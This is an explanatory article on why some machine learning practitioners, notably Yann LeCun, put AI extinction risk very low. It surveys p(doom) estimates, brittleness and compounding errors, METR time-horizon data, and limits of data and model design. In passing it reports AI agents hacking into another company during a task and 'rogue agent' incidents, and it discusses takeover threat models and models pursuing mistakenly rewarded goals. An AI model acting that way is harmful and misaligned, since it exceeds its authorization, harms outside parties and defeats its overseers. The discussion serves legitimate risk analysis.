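# Why some machine learning practitioners think AI extinction is very unlikely

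## Who holds low estimates, and how low they are

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from data, disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction, and their stated probabilities range from effectively zero to near certainty. Several prominent researchers and engineers give low estimates and cite their experience of building such systems as the reason. The best known is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the neural network technology behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn the public about the technology. LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now at his own company, AMI Labs, does not share their worry. All three know how the systems work, so a lack of technical knowledge can't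 explain their disagreement.

The question drew wide public attention in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon, who had also worked at its competitor OpenAI, wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on alignment (getting AI systems to act on human values), backed him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. The Los Angeles Times used that figure in the headline of *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

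### The systems in dispute

A language model is a program with a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers have it predict the next fragment of a word in enormous quantities of text, and after each guess an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right fragment slightly more probable. They then train the model further on sample conversations and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it responds to a request instead of merely continuing the text. Nobody writes down the rules by which the finished model answers. Although its developers know the training procedure in full, they learn what the model does mostly by trying it out.

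A reasoning model gets further training through reinforcement learning, in which it works through problems in intermediate steps and the algorithm strengthens the steps that led to correct answers. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, and keeps acting on the results until it finishes a task or gets stuck. The Los Angeles Times reported that by 2026 companies and consumers were using agents to compare insurance plans and negotiate with suppliers. That summer, about 700 agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company while solving a problem.

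Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at human level, and superintelligence usually means one that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Neither term has an agreed test. When the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, more than half thought AGI would require a technological breakthrough, and 69.6% thought superintelligence would. Some of the others thought AGI already existed, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the poll.

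### What a p(doom) figure refers to

People in the field use "p(doom)" to mean a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term started as shorthand in online discussions among people interested in rationality and AI, and it spread in 2023 after OpenAI released GPT-4. It doesn't specify what counts as doom, the time frame, or the assumptions behind the estimate.

One person's estimate can vary widely depending on the outcome in question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes biological extinction, a permanent loss of civilization, and irreversible disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose any real say over their future. Disempowerment could happen gradually, without a disaster. In April 2023, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had left OpenAI, put about 50% on humanity irreversibly ruining its future within ten years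 of building powerful AI, but only about 20% on an outcome in which most people die. Quoting the 50% as a chance of extinction more than doubles his estimate.

Estimates are just as hard to compare when they cover different periods or depend on different conditions. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several figures from the autumn of 2026. Hubinger's "greater than 10%" covers the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% if somebody builds superintelligence, and named no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, provided that governments don't regulate and companies don't agree to slow down. If Irving thought superintelligence had a one in ten chance of being built (he has not said so), his unconditional estimate of the risk from it would be about 5%, which is lower than Hubinger's.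 So the headline numbers aren't enough to rank these people by pessimism.

Two estimates of 10% can refer to different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts in a study for the MIT AI Risk Initiative also arrived at 10%, but for more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses within five years, without further safeguards. A large enough cyberattack could cause losses that large without killing anyone.

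A low estimate here means a stated or clearly implied probability below about 1% that AI causes human extinction this century. This excludes the many people who think a good outcome is merely more likely than a bad one.

### The figures near zero

LeCun puts the probability of extinction from AI below 0.01%, or one in 10,000. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate beside much higher ones from his peers, and press coverage in April 2024 added that this made it less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. Taken literally, that comparison implies a probability a hundred times lower than 0.01%, since an impact on the scale of the one that ended the dinosaurs comes roughly once in a hundred million years, or about one chance in a million per century. Both the estimate and the comparison are probably better read as ways of saying that the risk doesn't deserve attention than as results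 of a calculation.

Forlini (2026) reports from an October 2026 interview that LeCun still isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, applies "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article the phrase refers to recent incidents with rogue agents. LeCun blames those incidents on poor oversight and badly designed test environments and calls them "totally preventable".

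Grady Booch gave a still lower estimate in December 2023, when he equated his p(doom) with the probability that all the oxygen in his room would spontaneously move into a corner and suffocate him. Physics permits that event, but nobody should expect to see it in the lifetime of the universe, so his estimate is effectively zero. Booch is a software engineer who helped create UML, a standard notation for diagrams of programs. That makes him an authority on how large software projects behave, though he isn't known for training neural networks.

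The pseudonymous developer of the speech-synthesis site 15.ai gave the most carefully specified low estimate. In September 2026 he put the chance that "humans are extinct by 2100 due to AI" below 1%, because he expects people will always find ways to intervene, even as AI gets much more advanced. Unlike LeCun and Booch, he named an outcome and a date.

In 2015 Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep learning project and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He gave no probability, and strictly speaking the comparison is about timing. Mars could become overcrowded one day, but nobody can do useful work on the problem yet because humans haven't landed there. The comparison implied a low risk in the near future but did not address the rest of the century. People still repeat it as if it were a forecast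 about AI in general.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave an estimate of 0% in 2024, but he invests in AI systems and doesn't train them, so he isn't a practitioner. Other technical doubters give no number, and some object to assigning one at all. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues against one path to extinction, an engineered plague. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compares making a pathogen to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece brings down the whole structure. His argument draws on his doctorate in microbiology at least as much as on his work with AI, and it lowers the probability of extinction by that path but not by others.

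Estimates within this group differ more than they appear to. A one in 10,000 chance of killing 8.3 billion people means an expected 830,000 deaths, which most industries would consider a serious hazard. Booch's comparison to oxygen molecules implies an expected toll of effectively zero. People who call the risk "near zero" can therefore differ on whether they could consistently support some precautions.

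### Hinton and Bengio

In June 2024 Hinton said his own impression was that the risk was above 50%, but that he lowered his estimate to 10–20% to account for what other people think. When the BBC asked him in September 2026 about a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, he said it "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Headlines tend to omit this second remark, though International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also reports it.

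Bengio's best-known estimate, from July 2023, is a chance of around 20% that things turn out "catastrophic". He based it partly on a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level capabilities within a decade and a better than even chance that AI, or humans using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. His estimate therefore includes deliberate misuse by people and covers catastrophes short of extinction. These definitions account for part of the gap between him and LeCun, but it can't be a large part, because 20% is two thousand times LeCun's 0.01%.

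### Where the group stands among its peers

Famous people who volunteer an estimate make a poor sample. The best attempt at a wider one is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, drawn from researchers who had published at six leading venues. They are technical people, and many have trained models themselves.

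AI Impacts asked the researchers it surveyed about the risk in several ways. In the plainest version, it asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question. When the question was limited to the next 100 years, the median was the same and the mean was 14.4%, which is the figure newspapers usually quote. Both means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers.

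Another version, whose wording appears in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, asked about extinction or disempowerment through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". In the published results for 2023, its median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could end in catastrophe, so this outcome can't be more probable than the broader one, yet its median was higher. Mentioning a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. A twofold difference between medians in these surveys may therefore reflect only phrasing.

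Low estimates like LeCun's are a minority position among published researchers, but too common to call eccentric. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers to the plain question ran from 0% to 70%, so at least one respondent in twenty answered zero or something that rounds to it. The median was 5%, so fewer than half can have answered below 1%. Low estimates also do not simply track optimism about AI. Of the 2023 respondents, 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones.

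The 2024 survey had 1,580 respondents. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or similar disempowerment, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, so the median answer to that question was at least 10%. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, likewise speaks of a median of "something like a 10% chance" in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). In 2023 the share giving at least 10% varied between 38% and 51% depending on the wording, so "over half" could mean a large shift or almost none. These figures don't establish that the typical researcher's estimate doubled in a year. In the much smaller Cybernews poll of October 2026, more than four in ten also gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century, Alliancy reports.

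Skeptics fairly complain that if people who find the question silly don't respond, the survey results lose low answers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions, because many of them seemed to him to presuppose the doomers' perspective. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his refusal and gives the number of invitations as about 20,000, so roughly one researcher in seven took part. Self-selection can have a very large effect. When the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard was asked nearly the same question beforehand, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. AI Impacts recruited far more broadly than that, but its medians may well be somewhat higher than those of the whole profession, and nobody has shown by how much.

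Building AI may not make someone good at forecasting its effects. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) gave estimates roughly ten times lower than domain experts did, a gap that Kauk cites as typical of the disagreement. This gives LeCun's side some support, but the superforecasters reached their low estimates without the experience that he and others give as the reason for theirs.

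### From experience to a number

There are no past AI extinctions from which to calculate a rate, so a low estimate has to come from an argument. These practitioners start with what they have seen, such as models that break on unfamiliar inputs or faults that went away once somebody fixed the setup. They infer either that future systems will remain too weak to overpower humanity or that engineers will be able to control them, and conclude that extinction is very unlikely.

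The surer practitioners are that AI able to overpower humanity won't arrive this century, the lower their estimates can go. A practitioner who thinks such AI would carry a 10% chance of extinction can match LeCun's overall estimate of 0.01% only by putting the chance of its arrival at no more than one in a thousand. Years of watching models fail are good evidence about those models, but that evidence would also have to support odds of 999 to 1 against other people building such AI, using methods that may not exist yet.

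## Brittleness: systems that fail outside familiar conditions

Machine learning engineers often see a system pass its tests and then fail in use on something any person could handle. That experience can support a low estimate of extinction risk. The argument is that AI systems become unreliable when conditions differ from their training data, and more so the longer a task goes on. Overpowering humanity would be a very long task, in conditions no training data cover, with people trying to stop it, so a system this brittle would fail before completing it.

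### Why test scores overstate what a model can do

Developers usually split their data at random, train a model on one part and test it on the rest. Both parts come from the same source, so a high test score is good evidence only about how the model handles data from that source. Once in use, the model has to handle new cameras, new customers and new slang. Practitioners call this kind of change from the training data a distribution shift. Training corrects only the mistakes the model makes on the training data, so the model may do almost anything on inputs unlike that data. Engineers of self-driving cars know this problem especially well, because driving involves many different situations that are each rare.

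A shift is especially damaging when the model has learned a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training data for the wrong reason. Robert Geirhos and colleagues reviewed such cases in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). In one, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal marker in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had many more pneumonia patients than others. The shortcut worked just as well on test scans from the same hospitals, so a bigger test set from those hospitals would not have exposed it.

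Even without an obvious shortcut, the training data don't fully determine which rule a model learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting values. The models did about equally well on the ordinary test but differed on stress tests, such as distorted images. The researchers call this underspecification. A developer who sees only the ordinary score can't tell which of the models will work reliably in use.

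Image classifiers can lose accuracy after even a very mild shift in their data. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs that image researchers used as their standard test through the 2010s. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could, then ran existing models on it. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, although nobody had tried to make the new pictures harder. But the models kept almost exactly the same ranking, and each point of improvement on the old test came with more than a point on the new one. An engineer in 2019 could fairly conclude that test scores overstated how well the models would do on new pictures, but not that progress on the test was illusory.

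Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argues that observers who ignore this brittleness mistake a system's performance on a task for competence in the area around it. When a person does something well, we guess what else that person can do, and we are usually right. Someone who tells us that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also tell us what shape a Frisbee is and whether you can eat one. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), Brooks notes that the captioning programs of the time could produce the caption but could not answer those questions. He had already applied the distinction between performance and competence to AI's dangers in his 2015 essay *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise And Danger*.

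The Frisbee example is out of date, since any mainstream language model can now answer those questions. Brooks's distinction is still useful as a reason not to infer general ability from one impressive result. But it concerns only what an observer can infer from a performance, and doesn't limit how competent later systems may become.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent completes each with probability p, and a single failure ruins the task. If one step's result doesn't affect the odds of another, the agent finishes the task with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, compared with 90% of the time at 99.9% per step. An agent can therefore look nearly perfect in a short demonstration and still be too unreliable for a long job.

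The same formula also implies that small gains in per-step reliability can greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete. At 99% reliability per step, the agent has an even chance of getting through about 69 steps, and at 99.9%, about 693. Removing nine in ten errors thus makes the feasible task ten times longer, although a short test would show per-step reliability rising by less than one percentage point.

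LeCun applies this arithmetic to language models, which generate one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time and use each token as input for the next. In slides for a seminar at New York University, which PPC Land describes, he let e stand for the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, would be correct 37% of the time. LeCun considers the problem unfixable without a different design, and he writes of language models in the slides that "they are not controllable". He sees this as a reason to expect such models to be a dead end. Someone who expects them to become powerful anyway could read the same statement as a warning.

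LeCun's slides include the condition "assuming independence of errors", which he has acknowledged is a strong assumption. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts a 2024 interview in which the podcaster Lex Fridman asked LeCun whether a model might correct itself and return to the truth. Models often can, as when a reasoning model writes down a wrong intermediate result, checks it a few lines later and redoes that part. Errors also cluster, because a model that interprets a question correctly tends to get most of the answer right, while one that misreads it goes wrong from the start.

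Miranda (2026) writes in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is correct, and that the dispute is about whether trained systems meet its assumptions, especially when a verifier, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests, checks their work. LeCun could save the formula by letting e cover only errors that the model never repairs, but then the formula gives no reason to think that e is large.

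Letting an agent retry failed steps can make it much more reliable, even if the underlying model doesn't improve. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would finish a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts. If a verifier catches every failed step and allows up to two more tries, each with the same independent 90% chance, the agent gets past each step 99.9% of the time and finishes the task about 90% of the time.

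Programmers get such checks almost automatically, because faulty code tends to crash or fail its tests, but much other work has nothing comparable. When Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, examined failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), they found that models had become markedly better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating them. The agents still struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to seek out information. Practitioners who have mostly watched agents in such settings have good reason to be less impressed than those who use them for programming.

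### Time horizons as a test of the argument

METR measures how AI agents' success rate falls as tasks get longer. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates their success rate to the human time. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the predicted rate is 80%. These horizons measure the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans, but according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, people often misread them as the time an agent can work on its own.

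In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. This simple rule fitted METR's early data. It implies that success decays like a radioactive element, with the 50% horizon as its half-life, so doubling a task's length squares the agent's probability of success. It also implies that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, of the 50% horizon. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. His model is similar to LeCun's, but it measures task length in minutes of human work instead of tokens.

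The rule did reasonably well on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, but worse on later models. The first three rows of the table use METR's original tasks, and the last uses an enlarged set.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon under a constant failure rate | 80% horizon from METR's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 53 min | 56 min | 32 min |
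| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 52 min | a little over 1 h |

Claude Opus 4.5 could do about half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but it reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person less than half an hour. It did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than it would have if its chance of failing were the same for every minute of task length.

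One possible explanation is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate change over time. Its shape parameter, k, is 1 if the rate is constant and below 1 if it falls. He found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans, which suggests that people who get through the start of a task rarely fail later. Ord was persuaded and withdrew his assumption of a constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A falling rate doesn't fully explain Opus 4.5's results, however. With k at 0.6, its 80% horizon should be about 15% of its 50% horizon, or 44 minutes, and Ord admitted that he was "pretty puzzled" by the model.

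Ord raised another possible explanation for a falling curve in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half of all tasks have a high failure rate per minute, half have a low one, and neither rate changes. As tasks get longer, agents fail nearly all of the high-rate tasks, so the remaining successes come from the low-rate tasks and the overall failure rate seems to fall. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that it's impossible to tell from METR's curves whether this is happening or agents really do become steadier.

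Tasks do differ in this way. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao used repeated runs of the same task to separate the two explanations. For five leading models on the original task set, the results suggested that the failure rate rises at some stage of a task, though only under assumptions that can't be verified from METR's data. On the enlarged set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of agents that make business decisions, also found failure rates that rose during a run, with performance collapsing within as few as sixteen steps in one experiment. Researchers have not yet settled whether agents become more or less reliable as they work.

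The growth of the horizons is much clearer. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon at about 3.5 minutes for the first GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, roughly 200 times GPT-4's figure after three years. The 80% horizon has grown too, but between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6 it rose only about fourfold, while the 50% horizon rose about twelvefold. Before that, the two grew at nearly the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 and 207 days in data up to March 2025. The newest agents can therefore do surprisingly long tasks but still fail quite often on short ones, which is one reason an engineer and a forecaster can form opposite impressions of the same model.

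When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. In a March review of its own methods, METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to just over seven.

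The same review suggests that the gap between the two horizons is partly an artifact of METR's formula. Models occasionally fail very short tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve. As a check, METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, and the 50% horizon fell to nine hours even though the model was credited with more successes.

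None of these corrections comes close to cancelling the growth since GPT-4. The larger uncertainty is about reliability of 99% and above, which many practical uses need. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Ord points out that two curves that fit the existing data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of twenty. Engineers who say that agents aren't reliable enough to run unattended may well be right, but METR's data isn't enough to estimate how far off that reliability is.

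### Errors without a consistent aim

The usual story of AI takeover requires a capable system that pursues the same wrong goal through thousands of actions. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models fail this way or whether their failures are closer to random.

They used a standard split of a model's error into two parts: error = bias² + variance. Bias stays the same when the model tries again, and variance is the part that changes. If a model answers a multiple-choice question ten times and always picks the same wrong option, its error is all bias. If its answers vary, much of the error is variance. They define incoherence as the share of the total error due to variance, which runs from 0, when the error is all bias, to 1, when it is all variance.

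They generally took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Hard questions take longer, which alone could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were again more incoherent, though accuracy was similar.

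Within the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more coherent than smaller models' on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, although the authors call that trend noisy. They also trained models of different sizes to imitate a simple algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. The bigger models learned to aim for that point faster than they learned to move towards it steadily. The authors infer that advanced AI may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable behavior but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

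This is probably the best experimental support for the view that brittleness protects us from a takeover. But incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes more dangerous. Suppose a small model has a total error of 100, with 60 from bias and 40 from variance, and a larger one has a total error of 20, with 6 from bias and 14 from variance. Incoherence has risen from 0.4 to 0.7, yet the larger model makes far fewer errors of both kinds and can carry out a plan much better.

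The main tests also had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objective in them wasn't seriously wrong. They worry that where developers accidentally reward the wrong thing, bias would come to dominate as models improve. A capable model would then reliably pursue the mistaken objective. Their results give little evidence about how often developers make that mistake.

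### When unreliable systems are dangerous anyway

Engineers learn to judge reliability by what a product needs. A payroll program that works 30% of the time is worthless, but someone trying to break into computer networks may need to succeed only once. With a 30% chance per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. An operator can easily make many attempts by running thousands of copies of an agent at once.

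Like LeCun's calculation, this one assumes independence, and it can mislead in the same way. If the 30% is an average across targets, and an agent always succeeds against three in ten and never against the rest, ten attempts on one target still give only a 30% chance of success. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that real tasks fall between this case and full independence. Repetition also works only when failure has minor consequences. An attacker who scans a million servers can ignore the failures, but an AI system that tried to seize power and failed would alert everyone who could shut it down. Brittleness is therefore weak protection against harms that allow many quiet attempts, but better protection against a long plan that has to work the first time.

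An AI agent with access to important systems can do damage even when it fails at its task, for example by misunderstanding its instructions. The agent incidents of 2026 involved systems that were far from perfectly reliable. Such accidents can be serious, but most would stop well short of extinction, because killing everyone would take an error that spreads worldwide and that nobody contains. So a practitioner can expect many AI accidents and still think extinction is very unlikely.

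To keep that estimate below 1% for the whole century, the practitioner also needs a reason to think that time horizons will stop growing before AI systems can carry out very long plans, or that people could still stop systems capable of such plans.

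## Limits of data, hardware and current model designs

Time horizons could stop growing if developers ran out of something their methods depend on, and several practitioners expect this soon. Some point to the finite supply of human writing or to chips that no longer improve as they used to. Others, including LeCun, think the design of language models is itself a dead end.

### How much text is left

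Developers have improved language models largely by using more parameters, computing power and text. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated how long the supply of text would last, and they later updated their work with figures for 2024. Most of them work at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

The researchers started with Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion web pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty in each figure, their central estimate was 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10–40% of web text is good enough to train on, but developers can use the same text several times, which the researchers treat as equivalent to having up to five times as much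 text. These two adjustments nearly cancel out, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

The largest training sets of the time had around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years. The median forecast is therefore 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

Villalobos and colleagues suggest that developers could then turn to synthetic data (text that models generate), other kinds of data, or methods that learn more from each token, and they don't predict that progress will end. In 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that a lack of data would halt scaling at only 10%. The forecast may well be right, but it covers only one input to one training method.

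In 2023, machine learning researcher Jacob Buckman argued that data is the bottleneck even for AI that improves itself, because a model's abilities depend on its dataset, people build the datasets, and nobody knew how to automate that work well. In his view, an AI system that wrote better code for its successor would still have to wait for people to assemble new training data.

### Training on checked answers

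By late 2023 researchers had a partial way around this bottleneck. *Import AI 353* (Clark, 2023) describes ReST-EM, a method in which Google DeepMind researchers had a model write many solutions to each problem, kept the ones that passed a check, trained the model on them and repeated the cycle. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models uses the same basic idea, so a single problem with a checkable answer can yield thousands of attempts to learn from without more human text.

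Mathematics shows how far this approach can go. Epoch's FrontierMath is a collection of very hard math problems whose answers a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

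These scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had errors, and the best model of 2025 had solved all of those without getting credit, its true score would still have been below 50%.

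Programming scores rose too, though they call for more caution. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 455* that the best score on SWE-Bench, a test in which models fix real software problems, went from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview. However, OpenAI said in February 2026 that leading models had seen some problems from the most widely used version of the test during training. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes how AI companies, which can't train on the test itself, pay thousands to millions of dollars for new data that "looks practically identical". High scores are then weaker evidence of general ability, but they still show that a company can overcome a shortage of data for a particular task if it's willing to pay.

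The checks don't always have to be strict. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents*, Dettmers (2026) describes how his small team at the Allen Institute for AI trained a coding agent with only 32 GPUs, the chips that AI models run on. They gave a model working code and told it there was a bug downstream from a randomly chosen function. The model usually found something to improve, such as a missing edge case or bad documentation. The team had it describe the change in the form of a bug report, then solve that report starting from the original code. Instead of running tests, they checked how much the two solutions overlapped. A mid-sized model trained on such data from a private codebase matched or beat the model that had generated the data, at least on that codebase.

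These results refute the claim that models can't get beyond the human text they have read, at least in mathematics and programming. Buckman's argument is stronger where no program can check the answer. It may take years to find out whether a business strategy was good, for example, and even then people may disagree. Companies are trying to solve this problem by buying and generating data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* puts their spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year, and reports guesses that generating data takes up around 20% of their computing power. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that gaps in the data will slow self-improving AI but not stop it. A delay of several years would matter a lot to a forecast for 2030 but very little to one for the whole century.

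### LeCun's four-year-old

LeCun thinks that developers are using the wrong kind of data, however much of it they have. He compares what a language model reads with what a child sees, in a calculation that Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, reproduces. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. LeCun assumes a million optic nerve fibers per eye, each carrying 10 bytes per second:

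57.6 million seconds × 2 million fibers × 10 bytes per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A large language model trains on about 10¹³ tokens of roughly two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. The child has therefore taken in 58 times as much data, though LeCun puts the figure at 50. Yet a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read the model's training text.

LeCun has since changed the figures. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a version in which all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes and the child has seen about the same amount. Assuming the same waking hours and number of fibers, each fiber carries just under one byte per second, less than a tenth of the earlier rate. In the earlier version, the child had seen fifty times as much data as the text contained, but LeCun still concludes that text carries too little information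 for a system to learn from it how the world works.

Raw bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn. A child who stares at a wall for an hour learns next to nothing but takes in 72 billion bytes, on the first set of figures. LeCun considers the repetition in video useful, because a system can learn by predicting one part from another. But people born blind miss nearly all of this data and still learn to reason and plan. A comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* raises blind and deafblind people as a test of the comparison, and adds that a fair count would include the images that leading models train on.

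If you count words, the model has far more data than the child. Frank (2023) estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five and around 200 million by twenty. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on 500 billion tokens, roughly 2,000 times what the twenty-year-old has heard. LeCun is right that people learn from far fewer examples than models do. The FrontierMath results don't contradict him, since a model may have needed a huge number of attempts to become that good. It's less clear why needing more examples should make AI safe. When each attempt takes little compute, a developer can run millions of them in a data center and copy the finished model as often as needed.

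### World models

LeCun's objections to the design of language models concern planning as well as compounding errors. To plan, in his sense, a system has to predict the results of several possible actions, compare them with its goal, and only then act. This requires a world model, which predicts how a situation will change. He doubts that a system can learn a good model of the physical world from text, because people seldom write down what everybody knows, such as that a cup falls when you let go of it.

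A system that has to predict every pixel of a video produces a blur when the next few seconds could go in many ways, as when a ball rolls towards a crowd, because blending the possibilities gives the smallest average error. LeCun's alternative is JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). One neural network turns the visible part of a scene into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the part that isn't visible yet. A third network tries to predict the second list from the first. The system can then ignore details that nobody could predict, like the flutter of each leaf, and keep what matters, like where the ball is heading. If the third network also receives a proposed action, the system can compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. Developers have to prevent the networks from giving every scene the same list, which would make the predictions perfect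 but useless.

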